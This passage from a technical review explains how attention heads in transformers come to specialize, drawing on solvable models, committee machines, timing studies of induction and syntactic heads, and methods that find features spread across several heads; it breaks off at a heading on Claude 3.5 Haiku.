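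The differentiated phase also delays specialization, because the best solution in that phase uses the second head to fit noise. Strong regularization increases the data needed for specialization too, because it heavily penalizes any long key vector. At some dataset sizes, the heads therefore specialize only if the regularization is neither too weak nor too strong.

### From strong features to weak ones

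If all features have a mean of zero, the model goes through a series of transitions as the amount of data increases. In one example, the layer had four heads and the two features had strengths 5 and 4. Below the first threshold, the model recovered neither feature, and its test error at first rose with more data because it was fitting noise. Above the first threshold, the heads split over the stronger feature, and above the second, they also split over the weaker one. When the features were equally strong, the model recovered both at the same threshold.

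This order does not come from the path that training takes, because it is a property of the best solution for each dataset. Part of it is in the data themselves. Catteau and colleagues show that even the best possible method can detect a feature of strength $\nu$ only if

$$\alpha>\frac1{\nu^2}.$$

For $D=4{,}000$, that means more than 160 sequences for the feature of strength 5 and more than 250 for the feature of strength 4. The attention layer needs more than the minimum for each feature.

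Catteau and colleagues found a similar cascade in the task from *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, where heads learn three groups of earlier positions in order of importance. They trained a transformer to convergence on fixed datasets of increasing size. The larger the dataset, the more groups the final model used, starting with the most important. The tokens in this task depended on one another, unlike the independent noise in the theory.

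### The same curvature sets the data threshold and the training time

Near the symmetric state, one number governs both how much data the heads need and how long they take to separate. Take features with a mean of zero, let $m$ be the size of the split over the strongest one, and let the expected error be

$$E(m)\approx E(0)-\tfrac12Cm^2.$$

The curvature $C$ measures how much the model gains from a small split. For a fixed dataset with strong regularization, the quantity to minimize is approximately

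$$\alpha E(m)+\tfrac12\lambda m^2\approx \alpha E(0)+\tfrac12(\lambda-\alpha C)\,m^2.$$

If $\alpha C$ is less than $\lambda$, the penalty outweighs the gain, so the best split is zero. The heads specialize when $\alpha$ exceeds $\lambda/C$.

In training on fresh data without regularization, the split grows as $e^{C\tau}$ from a starting size of about $\eta/\sqrt D$. It becomes noticeable at time $\tau\approx(1/C)\log(\sqrt D/\eta)$. So in the appropriate limits,

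$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{threshold}}}{\lambda}=\frac{\tau_{\text{separation}}}{\log(\sqrt D/\eta)}=\frac1C.$$

Catteau and colleagues tested this with one feature of strength 8, two heads, five tokens, $D=5{,}000$, $\lambda=3$ and $\eta=0.001$. Because they define the error with a factor of one half, $C$ is 0.384, half the growth rate $c$ from before. The formula predicts a threshold of 7.8 sequences per dimension, about 39,000 in all, and a separation time of about 29. In their simulations, the heads specialized close to the predicted threshold and time. Doubling the feature's strength would halve both values, while doubling $\lambda$ would double only the data threshold.

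With a fixed dataset, a constant multiple of $D$ sequences is enough if the optimizer can keep reusing them. Training on fresh data uses somewhat more than $D\log D$ sequences, because every step takes new ones while the small initial difference grows.

During ordinary language-model training, the model sees more data as training goes on, so a sudden drop in the loss might mean either that it has seen enough data to specialize or that the optimizer has escaped a symmetric state. Catteau and colleagues trained small BERT models on fixed datasets of different sizes, which can help to tell these explanations apart. The formula covers only the first feature, strong regularization and very small initial weights.

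### Committee machines

The same mathematics was studied before transformers in committee machines, which are networks with one hidden layer whose units all have the same fixed output weight, so exchanging two units does not change the output. In the standard experiment, a "student" network learns from examples labeled by a "teacher" network of the same kind. According to *The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018), the student's units remain identical below a critical number of examples per input dimension, even with optimal learning. Above that number, each unit matches one of the teacher's. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) gives the critical number for two units as about 2.04.

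The delay during training also has a precedent in committee machines. Saad and Solla traced a long plateau in the error of these networks to an unstable state in which every student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit, as Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) recount in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*. The plateau ends when small initial asymmetries have grown exponentially. *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* found that a theory of the best solutions for a fixed training set describes the plateaus that occur when gradient descent uses that set. This is an early parallel to the link between data and training time.

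Committee machines can also stay unspecialized when they have enough data to specialize, which did not happen to the attention layers in these studies. In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr studied units with a smooth response in the limit of very noisy training. With two units, specialization began continuously, but with three or more it began with a jump. For five units, the specialized solution became the best at 46.6 on their scale for the amount of data, but the unspecialized solution remained a local optimum up to 62.8, so a network could get stuck there between those values. Catteau and colleagues report only continuous transitions, and their optimizer reached the predicted best solutions from random starts.

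### How far the theory carries over

The estimate of a wait of order $\log D$ applies when the numbers of heads and features stay fixed as the dimension grows, but in large models the number of heads usually increases with the width. Zhou and colleagues studied committee machines in which the number of hidden units $k$ grows in proportion to the input dimension, and estimated that specialization then takes a time of at least order $k^3/\log k$. Nobody has derived the corresponding result for attention heads, but the committee machine result suggests that their wait might also grow faster than $\log D$ when the number of heads grows with the dimension.

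Catteau and colleagues' predictions also depend on an unproven assumption. They used the replica method from statistical physics, which averages over random datasets by considering several copies of the model trained on the same data. To solve the equations, they assumed replica symmetry, meaning that every pair of copies is related in the same way. Mathematicians have proved this assumption correct for many problems with a convex loss, but the loss here is not convex. Simulations agreed with the predictions in the cases tested. The assumption is most doubtful at weak regularization, where the differentiated phase appears.

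Both theories describe a single layer without a residual stream or MLP. Each head has one key direction and a fixed query, so its attention pattern cannot depend on the current token, as it would in a language model. A full transformer layer with one head also solved the original single-location task in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*, but that does not test how several heads divide the work.

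The lack of learned value matrices probably matters most. Relevant and irrelevant tokens fill the same space in this task, so a value matrix could do little more than rescale a head's output. In a language model, the two kinds of token may lie in different subspaces, so value matrices, output matrices or MLPs could filter out what an idle head copies. Noise from surplus heads may therefore be a smaller problem in practice. Every head here also copies the whole token, so these theories explain how heads come to attend to different inputs but not whether they write to separate subspaces.

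## When specialized heads appear in small language models

The retrieval task has a known list of features, but ordinary text does not. Researchers studying language models therefore look for heads with a recognizable function, such as linking a verb to its subject, and record when those heads appear in training. Repeating the training with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and often the order of the data, shows which results depend on chance.

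### Syntactic heads in BERT

BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. Like Voita and colleagues' translation models, it develops syntactic heads, each tending to focus on a particular grammatical relation. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) calls this syntactic attention structure and tracks its development in BERT-Base, which has 12 layers.

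A word's parent is the word it depends on grammatically. In "ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests". An attention head's guess for a word's parent is the other word with the largest attention weight. The unlabeled attachment score, or UAS, is the share of words for which the best heads guess correctly. It was measured on newspaper sentences annotated with each word's parent.

In all three training runs, the UAS jumped at about the same time, during a steep drop in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterward, the models improved abruptly on BLiMP, a test of whether a model rates a grammatical sentence above a nearly identical ungrammatical one. After that, the UAS was steadier in some runs than in others. Across seeds, a higher UAS was not associated with better performance.

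To find out whether the model needs syntactic attention, Chen and colleagues changed the training loss to

$$\text{loss}=\text{hidden-word loss}+\lambda\sum_{\text{linked pairs }(i,j)}\gamma(i,j),$$

where $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between two grammatically linked words. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one encourages it. Models with suppression throughout training never showed the jump on BLiMP and ended with a higher loss. Encouragement lowered the loss early in training but made the final model worse. Suppression for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model at step 100,000, although the advantage faded in longer runs. Early syntactic attention apparently competes with something else that is useful to learn.

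The penalty applies to attention between linked words in any head, so the experiment shows that BERT needs this attention, but not that it needs a separate head for each grammatical relation.

### More text or more training

To separate the effect of more text from that of more training, Catteau and colleagues used BERT-Small, which has four layers of eight heads each. They trained separate models on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, each 128 tokens long, from books and Wikipedia. Every model received 10,000 updates, so one trained on 1,000 sequences went through them about 2,560 times, and one trained on 60,000 went through them about 43 times. They hid the same words on every pass, because hiding different words would have amounted to adding new data. They repeated the training five times for each dataset size, with different seeds.

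Each run's score was the UAS, on 1,000 newspaper sentences, of the checkpoint with the lowest loss on separate text. The average score rose sharply with dataset size over a certain range, then leveled off. Models trained on small datasets began to overfit early and did not acquire syntactic attention, so thousands of passes through a small dataset evidently cannot replace more varied text. With enough text, the score also jumped during training as the loss dropped, as in BERT-Base.

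Scores varied most between seeds near the rise. Catteau and colleagues suggest that such variation could help locate a phase transition, since physical systems fluctuate strongly near one. Averaging five runs can also hide a split between high and low scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found such a split in small models that learned addition. At many model sizes, their ability to add numbers longer than those in training was either high or low, depending on the seed. If syntactic heads behave similarly, chance may determine whether they appear at all near the threshold. However, the addition results concern performance rather than heads.

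The dataset size at which syntactic attention appears depends on the learning rate as well as the text, because each score comes from the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Catteau and colleagues tried four learning rates and found the rise and plateau at each one.

The overall score provides little information about the division of labor, because it measures only the single best head in the model. It counts how many parents that head finds across all relations, so one head could produce the entire rise. Catteau and colleagues also chose the best head for each relation separately. The four most frequent relations, which include determiners and subjects, all emerged at about the same dataset size. In the solvable model, by contrast, heads needed less data to learn strong features than to learn weak ones. The scores do not show whether four different heads found the four relations.

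### Measuring the complexity of a head

The UAS can detect a head's job only if someone has labeled the text for that job. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure that needs no such labels. This measure, the refined local learning coefficient, describes how precisely a head's weights must be set for the model to keep its performance.

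Freeze all the weights outside the head. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby settings of the head's weights that change the loss by less than $t$. The coefficient is

$$\lambda=-\lim_{t\to0}\log_2\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}.$$

If the loss grows with the square of a single weight's distance from its trained value, halving the tolerance $t$ shrinks the allowed interval by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so the coefficient is ½. If the loss grows with the fourth power, the coefficient is ¼, and if the weight has no effect, it is 0. The contributions of independent weights add, so a head with a high coefficient has many weights that need precise values.

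Nobody can compute this volume directly for thousands of weights. Wang and colleagues instead let the head's weights wander near their trained values, using small gradient steps with random noise and a pull back toward the starting point. With their settings, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=30\times(\text{average loss while wandering}-\text{loss at the trained weights}).$$

An average increase of 0.1 thus gives an estimate of 3. Wang and colleagues refined the measure to one kind of data, such as computer code, by calculating the loss on that data alone. The method assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training, so they trust the ranking of the heads more than the values.

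They applied it to a language model with two attention layers of eight heads, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. The heads' coefficients were similar early in training and later diverged. Grouping the heads by the similarity of their coefficient curves reproduced a classification by function: previous-token heads, a current-token head, induction heads, and "multigram" heads, which memorize common combinations of tokens. This agreement is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because each layer has only eight curves and the researchers chose the number of groups by eye. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more combinations tended to have higher coefficients, while induction heads, which follow a simple rule, had low ones.

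The two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. Removing that head mostly hurt predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. The two heads therefore followed the same attention rule but had partly specialized in different types of text. A search for induction heads alone would have missed this difference.

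Some heads also changed function during training. At step 8,500, one first-layer multigram head helped predict one set of token combinations. By the end of training, at step 50,000, removing it mainly impaired bracket matching. A second-layer head that specialized in brackets had come to depend on the first-layer multigram heads to handle nested brackets.

### Why several induction heads form

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) asked why a model develops several induction heads when one might be enough. Their two-layer model, also with eight heads per layer, received two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that matched one of the first two. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model could not memorize them. It had to find the matching image and copy its label.

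All eight second-layer heads became induction heads to some degree, with head 3 the strongest. Accuracy was 99.99% for the full model, 98% with head 3 alone, about 98% with the other seven heads together, and 75% with head 2 alone. Removing any single head other than head 3 had almost no effect, as in the pruning studies of much larger models.

Singh and colleagues then trained the model eight times from the same initial weights, each time leaving a different head active and disabling the other seven from the start. Every head learned the task almost perfectly on its own, but later than the full model did. When they trained head 3 with one other head, the loss fell almost as quickly as with all eight. The task therefore needs only one induction head, and the extra ones mainly speed up learning. Once they have formed, each adds a little to the same correct answer, so training would not lower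 the loss by removing them.

Head 3 also learned fastest when trained alone, so initial weights may partly determine which head becomes strongest. The order of the other heads was less predictable, with Head 1 becoming the second strongest in the full model despite being the third slowest alone. Across five sets of initial weights, heads that learned quickly alone tended to be stronger in the full model, but the relationship was loose.

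The later heads do not seem to have specialized in correcting the mistakes of the first one, head 3. On its own, head 3 failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences. Heads that specialized in correcting it should have done unusually well on these, but the other heads mostly did worse than usual, which suggests that the sequences were harder. There was some sign of specialization in copying. When the researchers gave each head perfect attention, head 3 made relatively more mistakes on labels 1 and 3, which heads 1 and 5 copied almost without error. But head 3 made only 58 such mistakes in total. This artificial task may also offer less variety for heads to divide than text does. In text, one of Wang and colleagues' two induction heads became more important for code.

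### Whether and when a role appears

Researchers can try to predict whether any head will take on a role, when that will happen, which layer the head will be in, and which head in that layer it will be. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) made progress on the first two in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They scored heads with the repeated-token test that Li used on GPT-2 small, and defined the point of emergence as when attention to the right positions starts to rise.

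For models that see each text once, they fitted the number of updates before emergence as

$$U\approx\frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in each batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence. The formula gives, for example:

| Sequences per batch | Tokens per sequence | Updates before emergence | Tokens seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 16 million |
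| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |

Predicted and observed emergence points had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. In each of six configurations, three seeds gave similar emergence points. Because the values cover several orders of magnitude, the prediction for a single configuration can still have a sizable error despite the high correlation.

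The timing of induction heads depends on the optimization as well as on the amount of text, since both the number of updates before they appear (third column) and the amount of text (last column) vary. Catteau and colleagues' experiment is compatible with this, because a model may need enough distinct text for a role to be worth learning and then enough updates to learn it.

In training runs of a billion tokens with 16 sequences per batch, induction heads did not appear when the sequences had 16 tokens or fewer. Short sequences contain few repeated pairs of tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues tested the effect of these pairs with artificial text based on real word statistics. They controlled how often a token A returned after an earlier "A B", and how often B then followed again. Induction heads formed when A returned at 10% of positions and B followed 30% of the time, but not when A returned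 at 30% of positions and B followed 10% of the time. Repeated pairs occurred at 3% of positions in both settings.

From 60 such models, they fitted a boundary for the necessary reliability $r$ at a frequency $f$:

$$r=0.156\,f^{-0.378}.$$

If A returns at 1% of positions, B has to follow about 89% of the time, but if A returns at 50% of positions, 20% is enough. The boundary marks a predicted attention score of one half, so weaker induction heads can form slightly below it, as in the example with 10% and 30%. Near the boundary, other properties of the data also mattered. In one set of fully artificial languages, only the language with both word categories and a realistic distribution of word frequencies produced induction heads.

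Singh and colleagues traced the effect of data on timing to specific parts of the circuit. They held some parts at their ideal behavior throughout training and observed how fast the rest learned. More characters slowed only the matching of images, while more labels slowed only the copying of labels. Either change delayed the induction heads, because finding the right label is of little use until the head can also copy it.

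Previous-token heads also appear on a regular schedule. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined nine seeds of Pythia models in each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In all of them, the strongest previous-token head emerged around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in that head's strength across all 36 models. Larger models started slightly earlier and developed stronger previous-token attention. Trott used only 16 checkpoints, so the heads may have emerged at different steps within the same rough window. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found similar timing for heads that may help to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, in one Pythia model with 14 million parameters and one with 410 million.

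### Which layer and which head

The layer where a specialized head appears is harder to predict. In Trott's smallest models, the previous-token heads were mostly in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and their position varied even more between model sizes. An induction head needs information from a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so in a two-layer model the previous-token head must be in the first layer and the induction head in the second. In a deeper model, the two heads can be in other layers as long as they keep that order.

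Which head of a layer takes a role is a matter of chance, because the heads start out interchangeable. Wang and colleagues trained their two-layer model from three more seeds and found the following heads, counting from 0 in each layer:

| Run | Current-token head (first layer) | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 and 4 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
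| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

The roles and their layers were the same in all four runs, but the indices of the heads filling those roles changed, as expected from symmetry. The number of heads in a role also varied, even though the runs shared an architecture and training setup. Each run had as many previous-token heads as induction heads. This could be a coincidence in four runs, and Singh and colleagues found no such pairing in their model, where three previous-token heads fed several induction heads in overlapping combinations.

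Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared heads across training runs without assigning them roles. They trained small GPT-style models from up to 50 seeds per architecture. For each head in one run, they found the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of every other run, then averaged these similarities. In an eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. When they searched all layers, most of the best matches were still in the same layer, but those for middle-layer heads were often in neighboring layers.

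These scores probably overstate how well individual heads correspond. The first token can attend only to itself, so on a five-token prompt, two heads that otherwise never attend to the same token still score 0.2. Bali and colleagues also found lower scores on longer prompts. Several heads can share the same best match, so a run with two induction heads and a run with one could both score highly. In the early and late layers, where the matches were best, the heads within a single run also resembled one another more, so almost any head in such a layer would be a good match. A fairer test would compare each best match with the typical similarity between heads of the same layer.

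How reproducible the heads are across runs also depends on how the model is trained, not only on its data and architecture. Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models with and without weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. With weight decay, heads matched better across seeds in the eight- and twelve-layer models, while perplexity hardly changed.

The residual stream appeared more similar across runs than the heads that write to it. This gap is hard to interpret because the two comparisons used different measures, and the measure for the stream ignores rotations. Still, one would expect such a gap if separate runs divide roughly the same total output differently among their heads.

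## Features spread across several heads in trained language models

If separate training runs divide the same output differently among their heads, a feature may be a better unit of explanation than a head, and one feature may need several heads. Three recent methods break attention layers into parts that don't have to match individual heads, and all three found parts that draw on several heads. Attention superposition also requires the units of attention to outnumber the heads.

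### An earlier search in factual recall

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda originally chose to study factual recall in *Summing Up the Facts* because they hoped to find attention superposition there. A model probably stores many more kinds of facts than it has heads, so it might use combinations of heads to retrieve them, as in their code with two heads and three answers.

In Pythia-2.8B, many heads contribute to the same answer. Given "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote related words, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to "country" and promote the names of many countries. The model answers "Italy" because both groups promote it. Some heads do both. When the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, one such head adds about 1.18 to the score of "France" by attending to the tower's name and about 0.42 more by attending to the rest of the prompt.

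The heads could form a code only if different questions about the same subject activated different combinations of heads. But the heads that attend to the subject extract much the same attributes whatever the question is. One of them still promotes "basketball" when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from. The question therefore influenced these heads too little for the code to work, and the study did not establish superposition. It also did not explain why models so often have several heads that seem to do the same thing.

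### A separate mix of heads for each feature

Jermyn and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly with multitoken transcoders. A transcoder is a network that learns to reproduce the output of part of a model from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a multitoken transcoder, an encoder first computes how active each feature is at every token. The transcoder then moves these activations to later tokens with an attention pattern specific to the feature, and a decoder writes the result along the feature's output direction. The output at token $i$ is

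$$\hat y_i=\sum_f d_f\sum_j\Bigl(\sum_h m_{fh}A^h_{ij}\Bigr)a_f(j),$$

where $a_f(j)$ is the activation of feature $f$ at token $j$ and $d_f$ is its output direction. The transcoder takes the patterns $A^h$ from the heads of the original layer, plus one pattern in which every token attends only to itself. It learns the weights $m_{fh}$, which can be negative. Anthropic's five-unit toy model mixed attention patterns in the same way.

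Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, one layer at a time. Many features had attention patterns that made sense. One attended to surprising tokens, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Features for induction relied mainly on heads already known to be induction heads.

As a control, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At equal error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often attended between seemingly unrelated tokens. They call this result "a moderate update" toward attention superposition, although they write of "significant evidence" in their summary. They ask readers to treat the whole report as preliminary.

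The one-head version is a special case of the full version, so it was unlikely to do better. But exact duplication of heads cannot explain why it did so much worse. If two heads had identical patterns, a one-head feature could use either pattern and write twice as strongly without performing any worse.

However, heads can have different patterns and still do the same job. Suppose two heads copy the same information from the same token, but the attention each gives it varies:

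| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum | Best feature using head 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the cases | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.66 |
| Other half | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.92 |

A feature that adds the two patterns reproduces the output exactly. A feature that uses only head 1 has a squared error of about 7.5% of the squared output, even with the best scaling. A second feature for head 2 would remove the error but double the number of active features, even though this layer's two heads have only one job and there is no attention superposition. A factor of two to four could therefore mean that groups of heads share jobs and average out one another's errors.

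Shared copying is a less likely explanation for features with negative weights. One common kind adds attention to the current token and subtracts attention to the previous one, which no single attention pattern can do. Jermyn and colleagues do not know what these features are for, but suggest they might detect changes between neighboring tokens, as edge detectors do in images.

The number of features is weak evidence about whether units of attention outnumber heads, because the experimenters chose to have 100,000 features and each can write along only one direction. Several induction features have nearly identical mixes of heads, so they might be parts of one wide unit that copies a lot of information. Jermyn and colleagues grouped features with similar mixes to see whether narrow units, such as skip-trigrams, would separate from wide ones. The groups came in all sizes, with no natural dividing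 line. Counting the units therefore requires deciding how similar two features must be to belong to the same one.

### Features shared between layers

A multitoken transcoder covers only one layer, so Jermyn and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features shared between layers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a long list. The researchers trained one on the value vectors of all heads in layer 4, another on those in layer 10, and a third on both layers together. They chose these layers because the clearest induction heads were there.

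The joint autoencoder needed roughly half as many active features as the two separate ones combined for the same error. This is about the most that sharing features alone could save. If each separate autoencoder uses 50 features for a token, the joint one needs 50 instead of 100 when all 50 are the same in both layers, and still needs 100 when none are.

The way they combined the errors may have exaggerated the saving. They added the errors of the two separate autoencoders and divided by $\sqrt2$. If each error is a fraction of the variance in its layer, and the layers have equal variance, the error for both layers together is the average of the two. Dividing by $\sqrt2$ instead of 2 would then overstate their combined error by 41%.

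Jermyn and colleagues consider the result significant evidence for representations that span layers. It is weaker evidence for units of attention that span layers, because a head computes a token's value vector before it moves any information. Heads in layers 4 and 10 can read many of the same features from the residual stream even if the heads send those features to different tokens under different conditions. The outputs of attention layers provide somewhat better evidence, since Jermyn and colleagues found that letting features span several layers improved the balance between error and sparsity there too.

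### A layer of narrow heads

Transcoders inherit their attention patterns from the original heads. Low-Rank Sparse Attention, a method from He and colleagues, instead trains replacement layers that learn their own patterns. Each replacement head, or unit, reads one number from each token and writes along one direction. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of a layer, and only the 64 most active units write at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads of a layer.

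Groups of units share queries and keys because giving every unit its own would take too many resources. In Pythia-160M, each group has 64 units, and its queries and keys have 64 dimensions, as in an original head. Using fewer dimensions caused a large drop in performance, which suggests that computing where to attend often takes many dimensions even when the information being moved takes only one.

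Many units have narrow functions that are easy to describe, such as induction for last names or for the token "you". In Llama-3.1-8B, some units jointly identify numbers. Given "36+62=", one unit responds to a first number from 27 to 43, another to one ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to one ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. This resembles a code that represents numbers through combinations of heads, but several of these units could belong to the same original head.

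To count how many original heads each unit is spread over, He and colleagues express every original head's output as a combination of the units' outputs. This gives each head a share in each unit, averaged over more than a million tokens, and the shares for a unit add up to about one. The count is the smallest number of heads whose combined share exceeds 90%, so a unit with shares of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 counts as spread over two heads.

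The paper's main text reports that about 25% of the units are spread over several heads, but its detailed results for Pythia-160M show about half, with a quarter of the units drawing on two heads, an eighth on three and another eighth on more than three. The 25% may refer only to units that draw on three or more heads.

Both figures depend on the 90% threshold. A unit that gets 89% of its output from one head counts as spread, though most researchers would probably assign it to that head. The shares also reflect only what the heads write, so two heads that attend to different tokens but write in the same direction can both contribute to a unit. Testing the method on a layer whose units are known to be confined to single heads would show how much spreading it falsely reports.

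Averaging also hides how the heads share a unit. If two heads each have an average share of one half, they may contribute equally every time, or each may make the entire contribution half the time. In the second case, the heads would be dividing the work by input, and the unit would be a combination of two narrower ones.

He and colleagues ask why some units are spread across heads when earlier research found that a single head performs most induction. Their measurements partly support this contrast. In Pythia-160M, head 0 of layer 5 scored 4.00 on a causal test of induction, and the next-highest head scored only 0.89. Yet the induction unit for "you" is split almost equally between head 0 and head 7 of the same layer, which scored 0.62. A behavior can therefore depend mostly on one head even when several heads share a narrow part of it.

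Attention superposition predicts that one head will contain several units, but this finding is also largely a product of the method's design. An original head in Pythia-160M can write along 64 independent directions, while a unit can write along only one, so even a head with a single broad copying rule will usually break up into many units. The finding that one unit spreads over several heads is more informative, because the design does not require it.

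He and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the one-head control for transcoders. They fixed the replacement layer's queries and keys to those of the original heads, so every unit had to use the attention pattern of one original head. The layer failed to explain 12.4% of the variance, compared with 11.3% when it learned its own patterns. This increase in error is much smaller than a factor of two to four, but the two numbers measure different things. Reducing the error from 12.4% to 11.3% might take many more active units. Still, one original pattern per unit seems to be enough to reproduce most of what these layers write.

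He and colleagues had also cited *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) as evidence of superposition. That paper applied sparse autoencoders to the combined outputs of all heads in a layer and found some features to which several heads contributed. But each head's contribution to a feature can change from prompt to prompt in such an autoencoder, so several heads that write the same feature in different contexts would also produce this result.

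### Components of the weights

The third method decomposes a model's weights instead of its outputs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applied it to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads each. The method approximates every weight matrix as a sum of simple components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Training favors using as few components as possible for each token, and requires that the unused ones can be removed in any combination without changing the model's predictions much.

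The six heads' query matrices, placed side by side, form one large matrix, so a single component can affect the queries of all six heads. The same is true of keys. Most query and key components had nonzero weights in every head. In the second attention layer, which the paper examined most closely, only 15 query components and 48 key components were in use.

The paper calls this weak evidence that heads compute things together. To see why, suppose query component $c$ reads direction $v_c$ and key component $c'$ reads direction $w_{c'}$. Together they add

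$$(v_c\cdot x_i)\,\bigl(q_c^h\cdot R\,k_{c'}^h\bigr)\,(w_{c'}\cdot x_j)$$

to head $h$'s score for attending from token $i$ to token $j$. Here $q_c^h$ and $k_{c'}^h$ are the parts of the components that belong to head $h$, and the matrix $R$ depends on the distance between the tokens. Both parts can be large while their product is zero, in which case the pair does not affect the head's attention at all. Even a large product has no effect if it adds the same amount to every token's score, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

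Two heads can also use the same query component for different tasks. One might attend from a verb to its subject and another from a verb to its object. Both must detect that the current token is a verb, so they could share the component that does this.

The method encourages merging several heads into one component. If six heads always use the same query direction on the same tokens, six separate components would add about six times as much to the training penalty as one component covering all six. No part of the penalty rewards keeping the heads separate. A component that spans several heads therefore shows that they read the same direction, but not that they share a computation.

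### A causal test of shared attention

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also includes a causal test of attention to recent tokens. In the second layer, head 1 is the clearest previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but other heads also attend to recent tokens. One query component and one key component, both active on almost every token, raise the attention scores of recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query component had almost no effect.

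This is good evidence that the heads attend to recent tokens for a common reason, although the test measured attention patterns and not which predictions suffered. The query component also works with another key component, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens, to direct attention to the boundaries of clauses and sentences. The heads share this computation but specialize somewhat by distance. Head 4 can look many tokens back, heads 0 and 5 look back only a few, and head 2 attends weakly and only to the very recent past.

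The paper then examined whether the heads also copy the same information from recent tokens by comparing the subspaces they read from and those they write to, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary more. All heads except head 4 seemed to be at least weakly involved in attending to recent tokens. Compared with random subspaces, the ones they read from were about as similar to each other or slightly less similar, and the ones they wrote to were about as similar or slightly more similar.

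Copies of one head would have been much more alike. Most likely, the heads partly act as one wider head so that the layer can move more information. The paper goes a little further and describes the subspaces as non-overlapping. But each head has 128 dimensions in a 768-dimensional stream, so two random subspaces of this size have an expected overlap of one sixth.

Another query component, which responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" when a word like "it" or "there" came before, is less spread out. Most of its weight is in head 3, with some in head 5 and a negligible amount in the others. The two key components it works with have their strongest effects in the same two heads. The method therefore does not force every behavior to spread evenly, since it produced both a widely shared behavior and one with a clear main head in the same layer.

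The decomposition is approximate. When the model used only the components identified as important for each token, its loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The original had reached a loss in that range after about a tenth of its training. A behavior that depends on many small effects could therefore look simpler in the decomposition than it is in the model.

### Redundancy and shared jobs

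Ordinary models may spread features across more heads than necessary. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained models further while penalizing attention between tokens, until they used less than 0.5% of the possible connections. Explaining particular behaviors then required up to four times fewer heads. As with pruning followed by retraining, this doesn't show that the original model's additional heads were copies, because the extra training may have moved their functions into the remaining heads.

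Pure copying explains the strongest results poorly. It would not have hurt the one-head transcoders, and it doesn't explain why the recent-token heads read different subspaces. A better alternative to attention superposition is that several heads share one large job, either to carry more information or to average out errors. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* avoids the term superposition because a layer can spread its computations over several heads without having more computations than heads.

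The same idea might apply to the name movers in GPT-2 small and the heads that oppose them. *Summing Up the Facts* suggests that all of them could form a single unit, in which the opposing heads are part of the computation instead of a separate mechanism working against it. One could test this by checking whether the name movers and the opposing heads keep the same relative strengths across many kinds of text. If the proportions change with the task, the heads probably belong to several overlapping units.

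Repeating these decompositions on independently trained copies of a model would help separate what the data determine from what is due to chance. If language models behave like the models trained on factored processes, separate runs should learn many of the same features with similar combined attention patterns, but use different mixes of heads to produce them, even after the heads are matched across runs as well as possible.

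## Heads with one job and heads with several in Claude 3.5 Haiku

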